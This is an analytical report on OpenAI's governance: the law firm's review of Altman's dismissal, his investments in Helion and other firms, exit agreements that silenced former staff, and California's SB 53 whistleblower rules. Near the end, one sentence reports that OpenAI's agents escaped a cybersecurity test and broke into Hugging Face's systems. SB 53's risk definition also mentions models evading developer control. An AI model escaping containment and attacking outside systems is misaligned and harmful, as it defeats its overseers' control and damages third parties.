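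Taylor told reporters that the cause of the dismissal was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). He and Summers later went further, writing that the findings rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern had necessitated replacing Altman. The published finding is about why the directors acted, but Taylor and Summers made a claim about whether the directors had good reason to act.

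WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November had "accurately recounted" its decision and rationales. The main reason given in the statement was that Altman had not been consistently candid. WilmerHale therefore accepted that the directors dismissed him for the reason they gave, which counts against the idea that candour was a pretext. It did not say publicly whether they were right about his candour. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the directors "acted in good faith", but that phrase does not appear in the summary.

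WilmerHale found that the former board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". These findings are compatible with a wide range of conduct. A board can dismiss a chief executive for poor results, or because the directors have stopped trusting them, so almost any dismissal falls within its discretion. Conduct mandates removal only if no responsible board could keep the person, as with embezzlement. Most dishonesty at work permits dismissal without requiring it, and the summary does not indicate how serious Altman's conduct was within that range.

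WilmerHale's published finding was only that the board did not have to fire Altman. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, overstated this by telling Fortune's readers that the review had found the board should not have fired him. But Gerut also noticed the summary's most serious omission, which is that it never explained what had caused the loss of trust.

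WilmerHale was more specific about the former board's process. It found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without first telling key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's later testimony that the process was "rushed" supports this part of the review. It also means that WilmerHale was probably the first to have both the time and the access to check the charges properly, which makes it more frustrating that outsiders do not know what the firm concluded about each one.

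### Whether a written report exists

Press accounts disagree about whether WilmerHale wrote a report. OODA Loop reports that the lawyers submitted one on the day of the announcement. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, also refers to a report that OpenAI has not made public. But Ronan Farrow's account in The New Yorker contradicts the claim that the lawyers submitted a written report. OpenAI's announcement says that WilmerHale "briefed the Special Committee several times" and that the committee released a summary, but it does not mention a report.

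In February 2026 Musk asked the judge in his lawsuit to keep the review from the jury. His motion listed five exhibits: the resolutions for the board to adopt, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. A full report would have been an obvious exhibit, although OpenAI could have withheld one as privileged. Most likely, WilmerHale delivered its findings orally and journalists used "report" loosely, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

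If no report exists, OpenAI could not simply decide later to publish the findings. New directors would also have to rely on what Taylor and Summers remembered, or ask the lawyers to reconstruct the findings from their notes.

In their 2024 article for The Economist, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had not released the investigation report, which they evidently assumed existed. When the review ended, they said publicly that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight" should be unacceptable.

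OpenAI says the committee gave WilmerHale "the resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review". In their reply to the Economist article, Taylor and Summers said they had found Altman highly forthcoming in months of almost daily contact. Their experience is relevant evidence, but they were dealing with a chief executive who had just lost his job over candour and knew that his new directors were watching for it, whereas Toner and McCauley had dealt with him before his dismissal.

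PYMNTS reported that lawyers for Musk, who runs a competitor, argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary of the review while limiting their ability to examine its scope and independence. They also argued that jurors might defer to a prominent firm's reputation. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but barred the defence's witnesses from testifying that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. She reasoned that testing that claim would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself", and she did not find that WilmerHale had done poor work.

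### The changes the board announced

Altman regained his board seat on the day OpenAI announced the result. The board also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. OpenAI announced four governance changes at the same time:

- a new set of corporate governance guidelines
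- a stronger conflict-of-interest policy
- an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors
- additional board committees, including one on mission and strategy

The hotline comes closest to addressing what went wrong in 2023, when nearly all the directors' documents reached them through Murati and Sutskever. If employees can write to directors anonymously, the board has a source of information that the chief executive does not control. But OpenAI's announcement did not specify whether the messages go to directors or to management. How well the conflict policy worked depends on Altman's outside investments and how the board handled them.

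The announcement lists these as the board's improvements, without saying whether WilmerHale recommended any of them. Outsiders can't check whether the lawyers proposed exactly these changes, stronger ones that the board rejected, or none.

### Uber's inquiry in 2017

Uber, the ride-hailing company, by contrast, published the recommendations from a law firm's review of its workplace. In February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, described sexual harassment at the company and managers' failure to act on it. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, his colleague at the law firm Covington & Burling, to conduct the review. They interviewed more than 200 people. In June the board adopted all of their recommendations, and the published document was about a dozen pages long.

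The lawyers' first recommendation was to review the responsibilities of Travis Kalanick, Uber's founder and chief executive, and give some of them to others. They also recommended an independent chair for the board. An employee or journalist could use the document a year later to check which promises Uber had kept. Readers could also infer something about the lawyers' opinion of Kalanick, since lawyers rarely open by proposing to reduce a chief executive's powers if they think he is doing well.

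Uber published the lawyers' recommendations but not their findings of fact, so readers could not learn from the document what Kalanick had known or done about the complaints. He announced a leave of absence on the day the recommendations came out, but resigned only about a week later, after several large investors demanded it.

Uber published its lawyers' advice without the facts behind it, whereas OpenAI published a few of its lawyers' conclusions without the advice or most of the facts. Uber's approach was more useful for holding the board to its commitments, but neither company gave outsiders much evidence for judging a leader's honesty.

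OpenAI could have published more without exposing witnesses. It could have released a one-page table marking each of the main allegations as confirmed, rejected or unresolved. Some entries might have identified a source. For example, a line about GPT-4 Turbo could have pointed to Murati. But the committee could have left those entries out and said so.

### What the review implies about Altman's honesty

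A rough calculation shows how much an outsider should learn from the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Suppose the outsider initially thinks the former directors' main complaints are as likely to be true as false. If the complaints are false, a law firm would very probably reach that finding, say nine times in ten. If they are true, it might still do so six times in ten, because misleading a board is serious but does not oblige the board to dismiss anyone. With these invented figures, the finding raises the probability that the complaints are false from 50% to 60%.

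The same finding is much better evidence against embezzlement or a comparable crime. A firm that had found such a crime would hardly ever conclude that the chief executive could stay, so the six in ten would fall to nearly zero. The review therefore gives outsiders fairly good reason to think that WilmerHale found no such crime, if they trust the committee's summary of its findings. It should barely change their views on whether Altman misled his directors.

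## Altman's outside investments and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules

Sam Altman owns stakes in hundreds of start-ups, a portfolio he began building when he ran Y Combinator. Some of those companies now do business with OpenAI. After he returned to OpenAI in 2023, the new board said it had created an audit committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, and in March 2024 it announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. It never published the policy's details. It also did not disclose what the committee found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI’s Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026).

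Most of the public evidence about Altman's holdings comes from a Wall Street Journal report and Musk's lawsuit. Berber Jin and Kate Clark's April 2026 report for the Journal, which Mint republished, relies heavily on unnamed sources. A month later, Altman testified about his holdings in the lawsuit, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of them.

### How a company clears a conflict

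Suppose the chief executive of a delivery company owns a third of a battery maker, and the delivery company needs batteries. The chief executive should first tell the board about the stake, including its size and any part they have played in bringing the two companies together. They should then recuse themselves, which at its strictest means that they do not propose terms, negotiate, lobby colleagues or vote. Directors with no interest in the battery maker should decide whether the company needs the batteries, and check that the deal is fair by comparing it with what an unconnected supplier would offer. Finally, the board should record what the directors knew, who left the room and why the others agreed. The record will be useful each time the contract comes up for renewal, because the chief executive will still own part of the supplier.

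Delaware, where OpenAI's business is incorporated, rewrote its law on such deals in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21. Under the old law, if informed directors approved a deal, a court would not cancel it merely because of the conflict, but shareholders could sometimes still sue over its fairness. Approval now protects the interested director or officer from damages as well. A majority of the disinterested directors must approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts, which now expressly include any part the interested person played in starting, negotiating or approving it. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal.

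A shareholder vote or proof of fairness gives the same protection. Fairness depends on how the interested person behaved and whether the terms resemble those unrelated parties would have agreed to. The statute does not require recusal, so a company that wants recusal must require it in its own policy.

Under the new law, a director is disinterested if they have no material interest in the deal and no material relationship with anyone who does. If OpenAI lists its shares, a court will presume that a director meets this standard once the board has found them independent under stock-exchange rules, and a shareholder will need specific and substantial facts to show otherwise. The statute also limits what shareholders can usually inspect before they sue, mostly to formal papers such as minutes and the material sent to the board. Shareholders may never see an email or Slack message that contradicts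 the minutes, so it matters a great deal who writes the minutes and how detailed they are.

### Helion

Helion Energy, a company in Washington state, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman has owned shares in it since 2014, according to the Journal, or 2015, according to his testimony. He became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021, his largest single investment at the time. Under cross-examination he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company, a stake worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, GeekWire reports.

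OpenAI and Altman probably handled disclosure better than any other step, at least for Helion. Some of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 complained that they knew too little about his investments, but his role at Helion was known. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with the company and vouched for it as a good deal, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that she was uneasy about a deal with Helion, in which both Altman and Greg Brockman owned stakes, California Insider reports. She works for Musk, but both her account and Altman's indicate that the board discussed Helion and knew Altman had an interest in it.

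Recusal is harder to assess because Altman uses the word narrowly. In 2024, OpenAI and Helion signed a first agreement that gave OpenAI the chance to buy power later. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". A chief executive who follows that definition can still propose a deal, recommend it and help shape it before stepping out, and by then the staff know what their boss wants.

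The Journal reported that Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, half of a planned $1 billion funding round. Helion had fallen behind on its promises and was running short of cash. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in a round announced in January 2025. Altman's stake would have risen on paper from about $1.65 billion to about $10.7 billion, before dilution (the fall in existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares).

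Paper gains on shares can help an investor borrow. Altman has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan, which he uses to invest in other companies.

OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion for $500 million. At Helion's January 2025 valuation, that stake would have been worth about $90 million. Helion may have become much more valuable since then, but outsiders have little way to tell. Helion does not publish its research, and it missed its 2024 target for a machine that would produce more electricity than it consumed. The company says the machine hit technical milestones that strengthened its confidence.

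People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some OpenAI employees were also unnerved by the proposal, and that those assessing it questioned whether the technology would work. Some employees stayed out of a Slack channel about the investment because they worried that their messages might end up in court. That is a bad sign for both the review and the record, because directors judging a fusion company need frank technical advice, and some of the people who could give it were afraid to put their views in writing.

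OpenAI refused to make the investment in Helion that Altman had reportedly asked for. It is unclear from the Journal's account whether disinterested directors reviewed the proposal or executives turned it down before it reached them. The refusal hurt Helion, which by April 2026 was aiming to raise only $250 million, at a valuation of $15 billion. Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI and a loyal supporter of Altman, was due to lead the round.

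But OpenAI agreed to a deal that gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams. Altman testified that he knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month, writing that it was difficult to sit on both boards as the companies explored working together "at significant scale". Leaving ended his duty as a director to act in Helion's interests, but he kept his shares.

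A right to buy electricity may cost OpenAI very little, since it need not use it. Microsoft has separately agreed to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028, so at least one other large company saw value in dealing with Helion, though Microsoft is an imperfect comparison because it is also a major investor in OpenAI. But OpenAI's deal was valuable to Helion apart from any electricity sales. Helion cited the contract in talks with investors, according to people familiar with those discussions, and a successful funding round would raise the value of Altman's stake. A proper fairness test would therefore have covered what OpenAI's endorsement was worth to Helion and whether OpenAI got anything for it. Another customer in OpenAI's position might have asked for a discount or some shares.

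Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, to join Helion's January 2025 funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, according to one person familiar with the discussions. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have invested because it thought Helion was a good investment, but an investor who wants good terms from OpenAI also has a reason to please its chief executive. Delaware's approval rules do not cover an investment to which OpenAI is not a party, so a conflict policy would have to cover favours of this kind separately, for example by requiring executives to report when they ask OpenAI's investors or suppliers to back their own companies.

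### Reddit, Stoke Space, Merge Labs and the Startup Fund

Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. Helion accounted for most of that, followed by the payments company Stripe at $633 million and Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, at $258 million. The list also included Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in it was worth only $3.2 million, so a large deal does not necessarily mean a large conflict of interest.

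Reddit is the clearest example of recusal in Altman's narrow sense. He helped negotiate a $200 million data deal between OpenAI and Reddit, announced in May 2024. His Reddit holdings were worth more than $600 million when the company went public earlier that year, although he had sold them by the end of 2025. Molo called his involvement an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal had arisen from mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the background best. He said that other people were in the room and that the board would approve any final terms, and he called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

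The board evidently knew about Altman's stake, whereas the directors of Towers Watson did not know about John Haley's pay proposal. But final approval is a weak safeguard against a negotiator who does not push hard enough. Although directors can reject a price that looks too high, they can't easily tell whether someone else would have negotiated a lower one.

Altman had a financial interest in the rocket maker Stoke Space through his husband, who had invested in it through Hydrazine, formerly Altman's venture firm and now the couple's family office. In the summer of 2025 Altman asked Stoke about building data centres in space with OpenAI, and proposed that OpenAI buy the company or take a controlling stake, the Journal reported. After its reporters asked about the talks in December, people close to OpenAI said they were no longer active. Altman called orbital data centres "ridiculous" at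 an event in India in February 2026, but discussions about a rocket-launch agreement continued that year. A purchase would have put Altman in direct competition with Musk's SpaceX, so he would have had both money and a personal rivalry at stake, and conflict policies rarely cover rivalries.

OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which Altman helped to start in 2025. Merge develops brain-computer interfaces and competes with Musk's Neuralink. Altman sits on its board but owns no equity in it, according to his spokesperson. That removes the simplest motive for favouring the company, but he owes loyalty to Merge as a director, and to OpenAI as well. The two companies plan to build AI together, and he can't seek the best terms for both when they settle who pays for what and who owns the results.

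The OpenAI Startup Fund invested outside money, including Microsoft's, in young AI companies. OpenAI had put the fund in Altman's name, an arrangement it described as temporary, and said he had no financial interest in it. Reuters reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had ended his ownership and that Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund, had taken control. Helen Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned it. Even if OpenAI is right that he did not stand to profit as the fund's owner, the directors needed to know about his ownership, because whoever controls such a fund can decide which start-ups get money, and Altman invests in start-ups himself.

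### Brockman's interests

The House Oversight Committee (2026) noted in a letter to Altman that evidence at the Musk trial showed Brockman held stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman was never an independent director, since he worked at OpenAI, but his share of the fund gave him a more specific reason to stay out of decisions about Altman's companies, because he would gain if the fund gained from OpenAI's business with one of them.

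Brockman's financial motive was probably weak compared with his stake in OpenAI, which was worth nearly $30 billion in 2026. An overpriced deal that hurt OpenAI could easily have cost him more than he made through the fund. The tie matters more as evidence of how closely his affairs were linked with Altman's. To get a disinterested view of an Altman company, the board needed to leave both Altman and Brockman out of the decision, and it could do that only if it knew about the fund.

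### The chief executive without shares

Altman has never received a direct grant of OpenAI equity. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024, according to the Journal, while NDTV Profit puts his salary at about $76,000 a year. He told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I'm doing this because I love it." Tech Brew reports that he admitted at the trial that he had an indirect stake through Y Combinator's investment in OpenAI. Molo suggested that Altman had misled the Senate by saying he had no equity. Altman's lawyers afterwards accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Even a small indirect stake would have been worth mentioning to senators trying to find out what Altman had to gain.

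A serious argument for keeping the chief executive of such a company from owning its shares is that he should then find it easier to put safety or the nonprofit's mission first. If Altman owned 3% of OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026, his stake would be worth about $25.6 billion. If delaying a risky model cut the company's value by a tenth, he would lose more than $2.5 billion, whereas without shares he would lose almost nothing directly.

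This argument is weaker because some of Altman's other investments are tied to AI. Helion aims to power data centres, and other companies he owns sell to OpenAI or buy from it. Several of these companies would benefit if OpenAI grew quickly. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time securing energy and computing resources, the part of his job where Helion's interests are most likely to come up.

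Ten Republican state attorneys general argued the opposite to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets. Because Altman has no direct equity, they wrote, his finances "have only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance. Public companies usually try to avoid this problem by paying their leaders in shares and barring them from taking large stakes in outside ventures.

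But giving Altman OpenAI shares would do little to fix the Helion conflict. If OpenAI overpaid for Helion stock, Helion's existing shareholders would gain most of the excess. Altman, who owns roughly a third of Helion, would gain about 30 cents of each excess dollar, while a 3% stake in OpenAI would lose him three cents. The two effects would cancel out only if his share of OpenAI were about as large as his share of Helion. Selling his Helion stake would work much better, but a third of a private company with no revenue is hard to sell, and he may not want to sell after backing the company for more than ten years.

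Altman now regrets not taking a stake in OpenAI, mainly because of how it looked. In Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), he says this was a mistake, made for reasons that seemed good at the time, and that it confused people because it departed from the usual reasons for founding a company. At the New York Times DealBook Summit, he said he should have listened to Brockman, who had urged him to take shares. NDTV Profit also quotes him telling Vanity Fair that having no stake was a "big trust-destroying thing". His point is plausible, because people who can't see an obvious financial motive tend to look for a hidden one, and in his case they found that he had billions of dollars in other companies.

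### The board's defence

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, testified on 11 May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his interests in other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a reprint of another Journal report. Altman recused himself from the recent discussions about a Helion deal, according to the same report and to Helion's spokesperson, who spoke to GeekWire.

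The refusal to invest $500 million is better evidence for the defence than Taylor's praise, because a company that did whatever its chief executive wanted would have invested. Taylor spoke under penalty of perjury, while the people who described the staff's unease were anonymous. But he was judging a system he had helped to build, and he could vouch only for the interests he knew about. The directors could back his testimony with stronger evidence by comparing the nine companies on the court's list with what Altman had already told the audit committee, and publishing the date he declared each one.

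### Congress and the attorneys general

James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 that the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money was being used to inflate the value of companies in which their leaders held shares. He asked for a briefing by 22 May from an official with oversight of the audit committee, as well as all documents about that committee and every current and past conflict policy for directors and officers, going back to 2015. OpenAI did not immediately comment, and there seems to be no public sign that it gave the briefing or the documents. The letter was a request rather than a subpoena, so OpenAI was not legally bound to meet the deadline.

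The attorneys general sent their letter to the SEC four days later. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", an allegation that no court has upheld. A jury later rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether the Helion deals were fair. The attorneys general also argued that state pensions would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI, because funds that track the market would have to hold its shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The SEC declined to comment.

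Both letters cite the Journal's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. Republicans sent them while Altman was in court with Musk, who runs a competitor, and Comer had supported Musk's work on cutting government spending. But Altman is also an ally of President Trump, and the questions would be reasonable whoever asked them.

OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. The SEC's staff can ask for changes, but outsiders cannot read the draft until OpenAI publishes it, which it must do at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. In September Altman said the company would not go public in 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, so the attorneys general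 may have to wait until 2027 or later to see whether they got what they asked for.

The attorneys general want OpenAI to list every deal in which Altman sought its participation for a company he had a stake in, and to explain how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it, Columbia Gorge News reports. This is more than the SEC normally requires. SEC rules oblige companies to disclose deals worth over $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest, which could well cover the Helion power agreements, but they generally do not cover proposals that a company turned down. Under those rules, the proposed $500 million investment in Helion and the approach to Stoke Space might never appear in the prospectus, although they reveal more about how Altman handles his conflicts than most completed deals would.

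## OpenAI's exit agreements and the protection of staff who speak out

Boards often depend on staff for facts that the chief executive has not told them, as OpenAI's directors depended on Murati in 2023. Regulators and the public depend on staff too, because few outsiders can see what happens inside an AI company.

Contracts can stop staff from speaking out. A confidentiality agreement forbids people to share a company's private information, and most technology companies have good reasons to use one. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no private information. Companies usually ask for one when somebody leaves, which is also when that person can first speak without risking their job.

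### What people had to sign when they left

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages as they work. Vested equity is therefore pay they have already earned. According to Business Insider, it often makes up most of a technology worker's compensation.

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was using vested equity to keep former staff quiet. The exit papers banned them from criticising the company for life, according to her article, which Futurism quotes. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

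The secrecy clause also kept outsiders from knowing whether former employees had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them, so their silence was not evidence that all was well.

Piper's second article, on 22 May, drew on leaked documents and unnamed former employees to explain how the threat worked. A holding company managed the staff's equity, and its incorporation papers gave OpenAI wide power to cancel that equity or stop people from selling it. Departing employees received a termination letter giving them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested units, and the lifelong ban on criticism came with that release.

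In practice, many departing employees had much less than 60 days to sign. *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees*, an Ars Technica article reposted by HITB, describes pressure to sign within a week, going back to at least 2019. A week is hardly enough time to get legal advice on a contract worth millions of dollars. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

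OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken anyone's vested equity. This matters a good deal to the people who might have lost money, but it is much less relevant to whether they felt free to speak. Someone with $2 million at stake who saw only a 5% chance of losing it would still expect to lose $100,000, on average, by criticising the company.

### What Altman said he knew

Altman apologised on X the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the exit papers should never have contained a provision about cancelling equity, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper's second article showed that Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, that Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon had signed the termination letter, and that Brad Lightcap had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Gizmodo concluded that the documents "suggest Altman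 did know".

Altman's signature is good evidence that he approved papers giving OpenAI power over vested equity, since he signed them 13 months before anyone was arguing about it. It is weaker evidence that he had read or remembered the clause, because chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. It does not establish that he knew managers were using the clause to press people to sign. His apology is vague on this point, because the word "this" in his apology could mean the clause or the pressure.

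Kwon told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay. If Altman's account is true, three of his most senior colleagues signed a harsh policy on former staff without his knowledge. A board would want to know about that almost as much as about a false apology.

Altman and other executives answered employees' questions at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles.

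OpenAI also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, but it did not release all former employees from the ban. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to "a majority" of them. OpenAI's statement, quoted by Quartz, made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the person. Senior staff are more likely to have the bargaining power to get that promise, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew the most.

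The old terms were still in force while WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal. Former employees who had signed them had a reason not to talk to the firm's lawyers, though there is no public evidence that anyone declined because of the terms.

### The "right to warn" letter and the SEC complaint

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Kokotajlo helped to organise. They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because these laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

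They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. This was their most contentious request, because it would let an employee decide when the other routes had failed.

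The letter's supporters made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one from Kokotajlo in the accompanying news coverage, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the allegations were so limited. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that worse allegations existed. The case for giving staff a safe way to report concerns doesn't depend on such allegations, because people with nothing alarming to report now may have something later.

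In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct reports of possible securities violations. The whistleblowers alleged that the agreements required staff to give up any right to a whistleblower's reward and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC does not seem to have announced any action over the complaint.

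### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements, as Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, confirmed on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. He said the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Severance is normally extra money that a leaver can turn down, so the pressure to sign was probably milder than at OpenAI, where people stood to lose pay they had already earned. But Anthropic started removing the terms only after Vox had exposed OpenAI's.

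In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). So at least one departing employee felt free to speak bluntly, though a general warning about AI is less risky to publish than a specific claim about an employer.

Outsiders know less about how staff can raise concerns internally. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assessed seven developers, including Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. California now requires the largest developers to have an internal channel for raising concerns and to tell the relevant staff about their rights, but its whistleblower provisions do not require companies to publish the channel's rules or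 the number of reports it receives.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a public body or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the general law does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53, an AI safety law signed in September 2025, extends protection to reports of some of those dangers.

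The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or have started training one on that scale. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Others may also have qualified, since companies don't always reveal how much computing they use.

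A worker who reports a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, so an engineer deciding whether to speak has to guess whether they are covered.

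The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
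- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Covered employees can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. They can also report violations of SB 53's transparency rules, such as a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. LawAI believes the general law protects all employees who report these violations. Neither law lists journalists as recipients.

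In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who foresaw this could have cited the danger of an autonomous cyberattack, but to be protected on that ground would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a person had directed the model to attack, LawAI says, the danger would not have qualified, however much harm was expected.

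Murati's complaint about the GPT-4 Turbo safety review would be even harder to bring under SB 53. If a published framework had promised that review, staff could now report skipping it as a violation. Without such a promise, the law gives little protection to an employee who tells directors that the chief executive has said something false, even though directors need to know this.

### Retaliation, and who reads the reports

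A worker who sues under SB 53 must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps workers considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether it would frighten other staff into silence.

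A dismissal at OpenAI shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Her concerns, as described, also seem to fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so the company might not have had to meet the stricter standard.

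The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. LawAI points out that such a fine will not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, although a lawsuit for damages might. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. This ban would have made part of OpenAI's old exit agreement unlawful, but SB 53 does not stop a company from paying people not to criticise it in public.

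The internal reporting channel is probably the most useful part of the law for a board. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share it with that person. Directors can therefore learn of a complaint about the chief executive without the chief executive's involvement.

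How well this works depends on who prepares the material for directors. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that directors must receive "summaries", whereas the statute refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. A summary written by management could easily omit important details. The statute also lets people use the channel in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with an honest but weak suspicion could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

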